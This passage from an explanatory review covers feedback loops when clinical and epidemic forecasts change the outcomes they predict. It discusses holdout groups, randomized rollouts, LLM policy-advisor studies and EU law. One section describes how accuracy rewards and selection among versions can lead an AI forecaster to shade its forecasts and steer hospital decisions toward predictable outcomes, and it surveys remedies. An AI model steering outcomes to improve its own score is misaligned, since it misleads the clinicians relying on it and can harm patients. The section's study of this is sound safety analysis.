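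They applied this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best holdout group had about 10,300 women, or 2.6 per cent, and the expected number of cases was 8,172. A second method suggested about 13,300 women and almost the same number of cases, so the exact size makes little difference. They advise erring on the large side, because too small a group makes the score less accurate for everyone else.

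These figures are only illustrative. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues didn't have the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with more patients. They also write that aspirin lowers the risk to 63 per cent of its untreated level, but their formula uses 37 per cent.

Patients who had a score but no treatment are a poor substitute for a holdout group. Doctors usually leave a flagged patient untreated for a reason, such as that the patient looks well, so these patients would make the untreated risk seem too low. A real holdout group can also be biased if doctors learn which patients the score tends to flag and start treating similar patients in the holdout group. One solution is to randomize by doctor or ward, so that each works either with the score or without it.

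### The objection to withholding a score

An obvious objection is that the hospital knowingly gives some patients worse care to benefit others. In the invented hospital, 20 people a year deteriorate because the computer gives no warning about them.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives harm more people. If the hospital never updates the score, the score becomes less accurate for everyone as patients and treatments change. If the hospital retrains the score on patients whose care it affected, the new score underestimates the risk of those the old one helped most. They prove that, under their assumptions, the avoidable harm from either policy grows in proportion to the population. With holdout groups and well-chosen update times, avoidable harm grows only as the population to the power of two-thirds, so a population eight times as large has four times the harm.

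This is a good argument for holdout groups in a large health system where patients' risks are changing and nobody records how doctors respond to scores. It is much weaker if the hospital knows exactly who received which treatment and has good trials of its effect, since analysts may then be able to estimate the untreated risk without withholding scores. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also accept that in some settings leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable. They think holdout groups are easier to justify for conditions that aren't life-threatening and that doctors already detect well, such as tooth decay.

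*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) assesses holdout sets against four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and justice. Justice is particularly hard to satisfy because the holdout group bears the burden while later patients get most of the benefit. Drawing a new random group for each model update would at least keep the burden from falling on the same people every time.

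The objection also holds only if the score helps, and hospitals often don't know whether it does. In the earlier radiotherapy example, a holdout group would have received better care than everyone else, and comparing the two groups would have revealed the harm.

### Randomizing days and hospitals

A hospital can test a staffing forecast by randomizing days rather than individual patients, because everyone in the department shares the same nurses. In the invented hospital described earlier, 40 people wait on a January Monday without extra nurses and 28 wait with them. If managers don't call in the extra nurses on a randomly chosen fifth of those Mondays, the records will contain both figures, but 12 more people will wait on each evening without them.

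A model fitted separately to each kind of Monday then forecasts 40 without the nurses and 28 with them. Refitting this model doesn't change its forecasts, whereas the single forecast alternated between 40 and 28. Boeken and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and every action always has some chance of being chosen. In these cases, one refit on enough data gives a forecast that is correct, performatively stable and, when graded by its avoidable error, performatively optimal.

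The hospital could also hide the forecast on random days and let managers decide as usual. This would test the value of the forecast rather than the value of calling in nurses. Experienced managers may call in nurses on most busy Mondays anyway, so the nurses could be very useful even if the forecast adds little. In either design, a backlog late on Monday can spill over into Tuesday, so the hospital may need to randomize longer periods or leave gaps between them.

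A group of hospitals can introduce a tool at different times, in random order. Suppose four emergency departments start using it in January and four in July. By June, the average wait has fallen from 50 to 42 minutes in the first four and from 50 to 46 in the others. A before-and-after comparison of the first four would give an effect of 8 minutes, but waits fell by 4 minutes in the departments without the tool, so the better estimate is 4. The delay is easier to justify because every department eventually gets the tool. With only eight departments, though, one closed ward could produce a 4-minute difference.

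These designs work less well when people respond to a public forecast. An app could hide waiting times from randomly chosen users, but those who see them may go elsewhere and shorten the queue for everyone. Comparing the two groups would show how the information changed people's choices but would miss part of its effect on waits. An agency could publish an epidemic forecast in some regions and not in others, but infections and news cross borders, so the forecast could affect the other regions too.

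### Recording the forecast with the action

All of these designs require records of who acted on which forecast. Xie and colleagues propose storing eight things together: the time, the data available then, the model version, the forecast, the rule that turns forecasts into actions, the action taken, the circumstances of the decision (including any human override) and the later outcome. For one of the invented Mondays, the record might show a forecast of 40, a rule to call four nurses when the forecast is above 35, only two nurses available and 33 people waiting. Without the note about availability, an analyst might assume that four nurses came and achieved less than usual.

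Even with such a record, researchers can't estimate an action's effect if managers always follow the rule. Exceptions can help only if their causes don't also affect demand. In Hu and colleagues' staffing trial, for example, nurse leaders often couldn't find enough nurses. Comparing those shifts with fully staffed ones might show what the missing nurses would have achieved, but not if an influenza outbreak both kept nurses at home and brought in more patients.

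A stored rule also lets analysts compare days just above and just below its threshold, much as Strobel did with rounded waiting times. Forecasts of 34 and 36 describe similar Mondays, but only the forecast of 36 triggers a call for nurses. Comparing such days gives an estimate of the call's effect without withholding anything, though only for days near the threshold.

### Tests where both outcomes are known

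Methods that estimate counterfactuals from ordinary records are hard to check because the records contain only what happened. In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Prediction in Epidemic Time Series with Time-Varying Interventions* (2026), Mu, Yan and colleagues simulated both the factual and counterfactual outcomes for 158 US counties over 168 days from October 2020. They fitted a model of individual people and their contacts to each county's reported COVID-19 cases, then ran it again with the school or workplace policies reversed. A strong policy removed 75 to 100 per cent of contacts at school or work, and a weak one removed at most 25 per cent.

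The methods that predicted cases best were not always the best at estimating a policy's effect. For workplace policies alone, a neural network that treats the policy as one more input had the lowest error for cases (0.74 on a standardized scale) but the highest error for the policy's effect (1.00). A method designed for counterfactual prediction had the lowest error for the effect (0.56) and one of the highest for cases (1.95). A hospital or agency that chose a model by its forecasting record could therefore get poor estimates of what its actions would do.

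The four methods that gave ranges were also badly overconfident. Their 95 per cent intervals contained the simulated result only 35 to 67 per cent of the time. In contrast, *SL-BiLEM* reports that its intervals contained the true effect in all 27 of its own synthetic experiments. A method's developers can make such experiments easier than a real epidemic, even without meaning to, so the shared benchmark is the better guide.

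Mu and colleagues' benchmark includes only counties where their simulation matched the real epidemic well, which excluded many with irregular waves. When they reversed a policy, they left the underlying infection rate unchanged, so the simulated people did not become more careful when cases rose. A method could therefore do well on the benchmark and still fail when people respond to the epidemic or to a forecast of it.

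The table below matches each design to the channels of feedback it can handle.

| Design | Feedback it handles | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Short forecast horizon | Policy and other slow responses | People who react the same day |
| Forecasting arrivals instead of crowding | Capacity, such as extra nurses and beds | Diverted ambulances and published waits |
| Conditional forecast | Policy or capacity, if a few clear actions carry the whole effect | Individual choices made on reading the forecast |
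| Allocation score | None, since it assumes that supplies don't change need | Vaccines and other prevention |
| Holdout group of patients | Treatment prompted by a risk score | Shared staff and infections that spread between groups |
| Random days or staggered rollout | Capacity across a whole department or hospital | Backlogs that carry over, and national forecasts |
| Linked records of forecast and action | Any recorded response, if actions also vary for unrelated reasons | Responses that nobody records |

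## AI systems that advise health decision-makers

In the hospitals described so far, different people and tools do each job. Software forecasts that 40 people will be waiting, a manager decides whether to call in nurses, and analysts later retrain the model. A single AI system can now forecast the crowding, recommend four extra nurses, explain why, and use Monday's result to adjust its advice for the following Monday.

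An AI advisor's errors are harder to correct when managers follow its advice. Suppose its model wrongly implies that extra nurses make no difference on busy Mondays, so it never recommends them. If managers follow that advice, the records will contain no busy Mondays with extra nurses, and the system can't learn that it was wrong. Managers who decided independently might have called in extra nurses on some busy Mondays, and the system could then have compared those days with the others.

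An advisor can also change what gets measured. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* stresses that policy affects surveillance data as well as the epidemic. If 1,000 people are infected and half of them get tested, a health agency reports 500 cases. If the agency follows advice to restrict testing and only a quarter get tested, it reports 250, although 1,000 people are still infected. A system that learned from reported cases would count that advice as a success.

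### Language models as simulated policymakers

In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) had the language model GPT-5 nano play the mayor of a city of one million people. Each week for most of a simulated year, the model received the latest case count and its memory of a few earlier weeks, chose how far to restrict businesses, and forecast the coming week's cases with and without the restrictions. In one version of the simulation, only the restrictions changed how people behaved, while in the other, people also became more careful when cases rose.

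Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan ran four versions of the mayor ten times in each world. The basic version tightened restrictions after cases rose and relaxed them after cases fell. Adding a paragraph about how infection, immunity and behaviour affect each other reduced the year's cases by about a third in both worlds. Averaging ten answers from the same model, all with this paragraph, reduced cases by about half in the first world and a third in the second. Averaging doesn't correct an error that most of the answers share, and without the paragraph the averaged answer did worse than a single one, with about a third more cases in the first world.

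The paragraph described the simulated world accurately, including whether people would take precautions on their own. Real officials have to guess whether people will, and their experts may disagree. The comparison also includes infections but not the economic cost of restrictions, so it doesn't show that the policies with the fewest cases were the best.

The best version's forecasts also had the smallest total error, but this is weak evidence that it forecast better. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan added up the weekly differences between predicted and actual cases, so an epidemic half as large would have about half the total error even if the percentage errors stayed the same.

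In *EpiWorld*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) let a language model try out measures before recommending them. A neural network fitted to epidemic data predicts how each US state's hospitalizations would change under a proposed measure. After a batch of simulated epidemics, another component writes short lessons for the language model to use later.

The system's proposals for the Omicron wave reduced predicted hospitalizations over eight weeks by 59 per cent, compared with the measures states took. But the same network that helped the system choose its proposals also calculated this reduction, and nobody can rerun the wave to check it. Memon and colleagues ran a better check on a fully simulated COVID-19 epidemic, where the network predicted a 22.0 per cent reduction and the simulator that had produced the data gave 25.5 per cent. The system was therefore not just exploiting errors in the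 network, although a real epidemic could differ from both the network and the simulator.

The stored lessons helped only in similar conditions. Lessons from simulations of California and New York reduced hospitalizations by a further 9.0 per cent in other states during the same kind of wave. Lessons from the Omicron wave, when stricter measures had little additional effect, made results 12.1 per cent worse in a first wave among people without immunity.

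### Forecasters that learn from their own errors

Other 2026 studies tested forecasts that are meant to support decisions. Makkuni and Joshi (2026), in *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, used past COVID-19 records from 60 Pennsylvania counties. They gave a language model eight weeks of hospitalization figures and asked for the next. In the counties with the most hospitalizations, its average error was 19.6 per cent, compared with 17.9 per cent for repeating the last figure and 15.5 per cent for exponential smoothing, a simple statistical method. (Each figure was a 14-day average that shared half its days with the previous one, so the last figure was hard to beat.)

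The language model did better when combined with a conventional model. When it predicted indicators such as ventilator use and the conventional model used those predictions to make a forecast, the error was 18.8 per cent, compared with 26.1 per cent when the conventional model used the recorded indicators. But none of the methods consistently anticipated changes in hospitalizations. The language model's own forecasts typically followed a change about a week late, a serious weakness for a hospital deciding whether to open more beds.

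*EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster that learns from its errors without retraining the underlying language model. It stores each forecast with the outcome, writes a sentence about what went wrong or right, and turns recurring patterns into rules. The researchers tested it on 81 weeks of US data from June 2021 to December 2022, revealing each week's outcomes only after the system had made its forecasts. The system chose the correct category out of five, ranging from a substantial fall in hospitalizations to a substantial rise, 62.9 per cent of the time, compared with 56.1 per cent for the same language model without the memory. After a new variant took over, the system recovered in two weeks with the memory, rather than five without it.

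In live use, a successful warning could wrongly lower this memory's confidence in the rule that produced it. One rule predicts a moderate rise in hospitalizations when a new variant is emerging, recent weeks have been fairly stable and fewer than 75 per cent of people are vaccinated. It had been right in 71 per cent of the 14 weeks that matched these conditions. If its next warning led a state to act, and that kept hospitalizations level, the system would count the forecast as a failure and lower the rule's confidence to 66 per cent. After six such successes in a row, the confidence would be below 50 per cent. The system records public health policies, but not whether the forecast prompted them.

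*EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors official data on more than 50 diseases, sets a warning level and writes a report with recommended actions. If there is enough data, it chooses among more than 30 forecasting models based on which had the lowest error in the most recent weeks. Its average error was about 10 per cent lower than the next-best system's on Chinese data and 14 per cent lower on US data. These tests covered only the forecasts, not the recommended actions.

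EpiGuard saves the procedure behind a report for later use if the task was completed and the report passed automatic checks of its format and content, whether or not anyone benefited from the advice. Its choice of forecasting model also has the problem described earlier for weighted forecast hubs. If a warning prevents a surge, the model that predicted no surge will look most accurate.

| Study | Test | Could the system's output change the data? |
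|---|---|---|
| Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan | Simulated epidemics | Yes, in the simulation |
| Memon and colleagues | Simulated epidemics and simulated alternatives to past US waves | Yes, in the simulation |
| Makkuni and Joshi | Past records from Pennsylvania | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Past US records, replayed week by week | No |
| Wei and colleagues | Past Chinese and US surveillance data | No |

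### How a reward for accuracy can favour steering

If a system is scored on the accuracy of its forecasts, and those forecasts affect what happens, it can improve its score by making outcomes easier to predict. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen after giving it. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, in some situations the only honest forecast doesn't get the best expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero or one. In their simplified simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common.

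Suppose an emergency department has a 90 per cent chance of overcrowding when the forecast is zero, and each percentage point in the forecast lowers the actual chance by half a point because staff prepare. The honest forecast is 60 per cent, which matches the resulting chance and has an expected Brier score of 0.240 (lower is better). If the system forecasts 57.5 per cent instead, staff prepare slightly less, the actual chance rises to 61.25 per cent and the expected score improves to 0.239. Understating the danger improves the system's score because it makes overcrowding more certain.

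If the chance without a warning were 60 per cent instead of 90, the honest forecast would be 40 per cent and the best-scoring one 42.5 per cent. Overstating the danger would then improve the score and reduce crowding. Whether steering helps patients therefore depends on which outcome is easier to make predictable. In both cases the score improves by only about half a per cent, so a system might need a great many forecasts to learn to steer.

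Honesty alone doesn't solve the problem. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers react by withdrawing their money or leaving it in. Forecasts of 10, 60 or 90 per cent would each be accurate once published. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for 10 or 90 per cent and 0.24 for 60 per cent. The two extremes therefore score equally well, although one means a fairly safe bank and the other a nearly certain run.

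A system that also recommends actions can influence outcomes much more. In the earlier overflow ward example, an advisor would improve its score by getting the hospital to divert ambulances, because the result is easier to predict, even though diversion works less often.

### When a system would learn to steer

Rewarding a system for accuracy doesn't always teach it to steer outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeatedly refitting a model to the data it has produced leads to honest or nearly honest forecasts, if the process settles. Each refit treats the data as fixed, so the model isn't rewarded for having made them easier to predict.

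*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways that steering could still arise. A system might compare possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might behave differently once its forecasts can influence events. Developers or customers might also keep the systems with the best records, and some of those records might be good because the systems had steered.

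*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this kind of selection in a very simple test. Software had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the most accurate prediction for each in any one round was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other stop varying in the next round. Ordinary training produced software that predicted zero. Population-based training, which runs several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, often produced software that predicted more than 0.5, which was less accurate but made its later task easier.

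Both cases used the same measure of success, but the selection step compared learners after several rounds, when the benefits of steering had appeared. A company could create a similar incentive by trying five versions of an advisor in different hospitals and keeping the most accurate one after a year. A version that had persuaded its hospital to choose more predictable options might win, even though nobody had trained it to influence decisions.

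### Proposed remedies

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design scoring rules for forecasts with two possible outcomes. If there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome, these rules can make the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. They do this by making the penalty for a miss large compared with what the forecaster can gain by making the event more predictable. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast this close to honest in general. A hospital could use such a rule to score forecasts of whether a ward will fill up, but not forecasts of how many beds the ward will need.

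In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) considers paying forecasters a fixed amount and using audits to penalize false forecasts. The fixed payment removes any gain from steering the outcome, and the penalty discourages misreporting. Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm this way. The auditor also needs to know what the true probability would be without the forecast's influence, which a hospital could estimate from a holdout group.

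Hudson proposes making two or more forecasters compete. Each one's reward is its accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals. Every forecaster predicts the result of every option, and the hospital judges each option by its most favourable forecast. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the hospital towards a predictable option, because its rivals' scores rise just as much.

In the overflow ward example, suppose the ward's true chance of success is 50 per cent. One forecaster reports this honestly and the other falsely reports 20 per cent, while both give diversion its true 25 per cent. The hospital opens the ward. The honest forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest forecaster gains 0.09 and the other loses 0.09. If both had said 20 per cent, the hospital would have diverted ambulances and they would have tied, but either could then have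 gained by switching to 50. A forecaster who exaggerated the benefit of diversion would lose once the hospital tried it.

Hudson proves that with this rule, the hospital chooses its best option whenever neither forecaster could gain by changing its forecasts. The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which a hospital would have trouble ensuring. In a simple simulated setting, training on the competitive score prevented steering and could also remove it from a model that had already learned it. A hospital would gain little from two advisors built on the same language model if both made the same mistake about the ward, because neither would expose the other's error.

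Krueger and colleagues tested another remedy, context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that no learner benefits later from changes it made. In hospitals, this would mean rotating versions of the advisor between sites. Context swapping worked in their simplest tests but not in a more complex simulation of content recommendation. It also assumes that the copies don't affect each other, but a hospital that diverts ambulances makes its neighbours busier.

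### What working systems show

The evidence that health software can influence decisions is much stronger than the evidence that it steers them to improve its own score. Nurse leaders in the staffing trial followed some of the software's recommendations, and some clinicians changed surgical patients' care because of a mortality score, but neither study tested for steering.

No working hospital or health agency received advice from the systems in the table's five 2026 studies. There is no good evidence yet that a deployed AI health advisor has learned to make outcomes more predictable in ways that harm patients. It could have happened unnoticed, because such a system would look successful in ordinary accuracy records.

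### When many hospitals follow the same advisor

If one hospital underestimates how many nurses it needs, it can often borrow staff or send patients elsewhere. This is harder when its neighbours make the same mistake on the same day. Suppose each of ten hospitals has a 10 per cent chance of a serious shortage each day, and a nursing agency can help at most three at once. If the errors are independent, more than three hospitals need help on about 1 day in 78. If all ten use an advisor that makes the same error everywhere, they all need help on 1 day in 10. In both cases, an average of one hospital a day has a shortage.

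An accurate forecast can also cause problems when many hospitals act on it at once. If an advisor correctly predicts a busy night across a city and tells every hospital to hire agency nurses, there may not be enough nurses. If it tells every hospital to divert ambulances, the ambulances have nowhere to go. The same advice might have worked well in a trial at one hospital, because its neighbours still had spare capacity. Published waiting times can cause a similar problem when too many patients choose the same department.

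Retraining can also become unstable as more hospitals join. Suppose an advisor forecasts the number of free beds at a shared overflow site, and each hospital sends 0.15 more patients for every additional free bed in the forecast. With one hospital, the response is weak and retraining soon settles, so a trial at any one hospital would not reveal the instability. Ten hospitals together send 1.5 more patients for every additional free bed in the forecast, and retraining then moves the forecast away from the correct value, as in the strong influenza example.

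If every hospital in a region adopts the same advisor at once, nobody can compare them with similar hospitals that don't use it. All the records used to update the advisor will also come from places that followed its advice. Introducing the advisor in stages would help, as would keeping some hospitals on a different system. Buying from several companies may not be enough if their products use the same underlying model.

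### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence a system's future inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures.

AI systems used in health can count as high-risk in two main ways. Some are medical devices, or safety components of them, that need an outside assessment under EU product law, and this probably includes many patient risk scores. Others have a use that is listed as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, prioritizing emergency calls and ambulances, or triaging emergency patients. A forecast of emergency arrivals, a staffing recommendation or an epidemic model for ministers would generally fall outside both groups,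 although all can create feedback.

The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices.

The clause also leaves some cases unclear. A system with a growing memory, like EpiEvolve, seems to continue learning even though its underlying model is fixed. It is less clear whether the clause covers a model that a company refits yearly and releases as a new version. The word "biased" is also hard to apply, because an accurate warning can distort later training data by preventing what it predicted. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but it doesn't specifically require hospitals to record what staff did in response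 to each piece of advice.

### Lessons for building an advisor

An AI advisor should state how it expects people to respond to its forecast. In Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan's simulations, a paragraph about such responses changed the number of cases by about a third. A hospital's advisor might forecast 40 people waiting without extra nurses and 28 with four more, and add that it assumes all four will come. Managers who know only two are available can then correct the forecast. The advisor should also state which conditions its experience comes from, since Memon and colleagues found that lessons from Omicron were harmful in a different kind of wave.

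An AI advisor should give a forecast for each realistic option, including the ones it doesn't recommend. Such forecasts can stay correct after people act on them, under the conditions set out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Managers can also see what they would give up by following the recommendation. If a rejected option is later tried, the results can show whether the forecast for that option was right.

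The system should log both its advice and what people did, and learn from both. Otherwise, a memory like EpiEvolve's would record each prevented surge as a false alarm. Weeks in which people acted on a warning should count against the rule that produced it only if the rule had predicted what would happen with that action.

Developers should score forecasts separately from the outcomes they want. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a reward for accuracy can favour dishonest forecasts, and Krueger and colleagues show that choosing between versions by their results can bring out the same incentive. One part of the system could forecast the result of each option, while another chooses between options using the hospital's goals, such as shorter waits and fewer deaths. The part that chooses should not be rewarded for accurate forecasts. When a company compares versions of the forecasting part,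 it should test them all on the same past records, because none of them could have influenced what happened.
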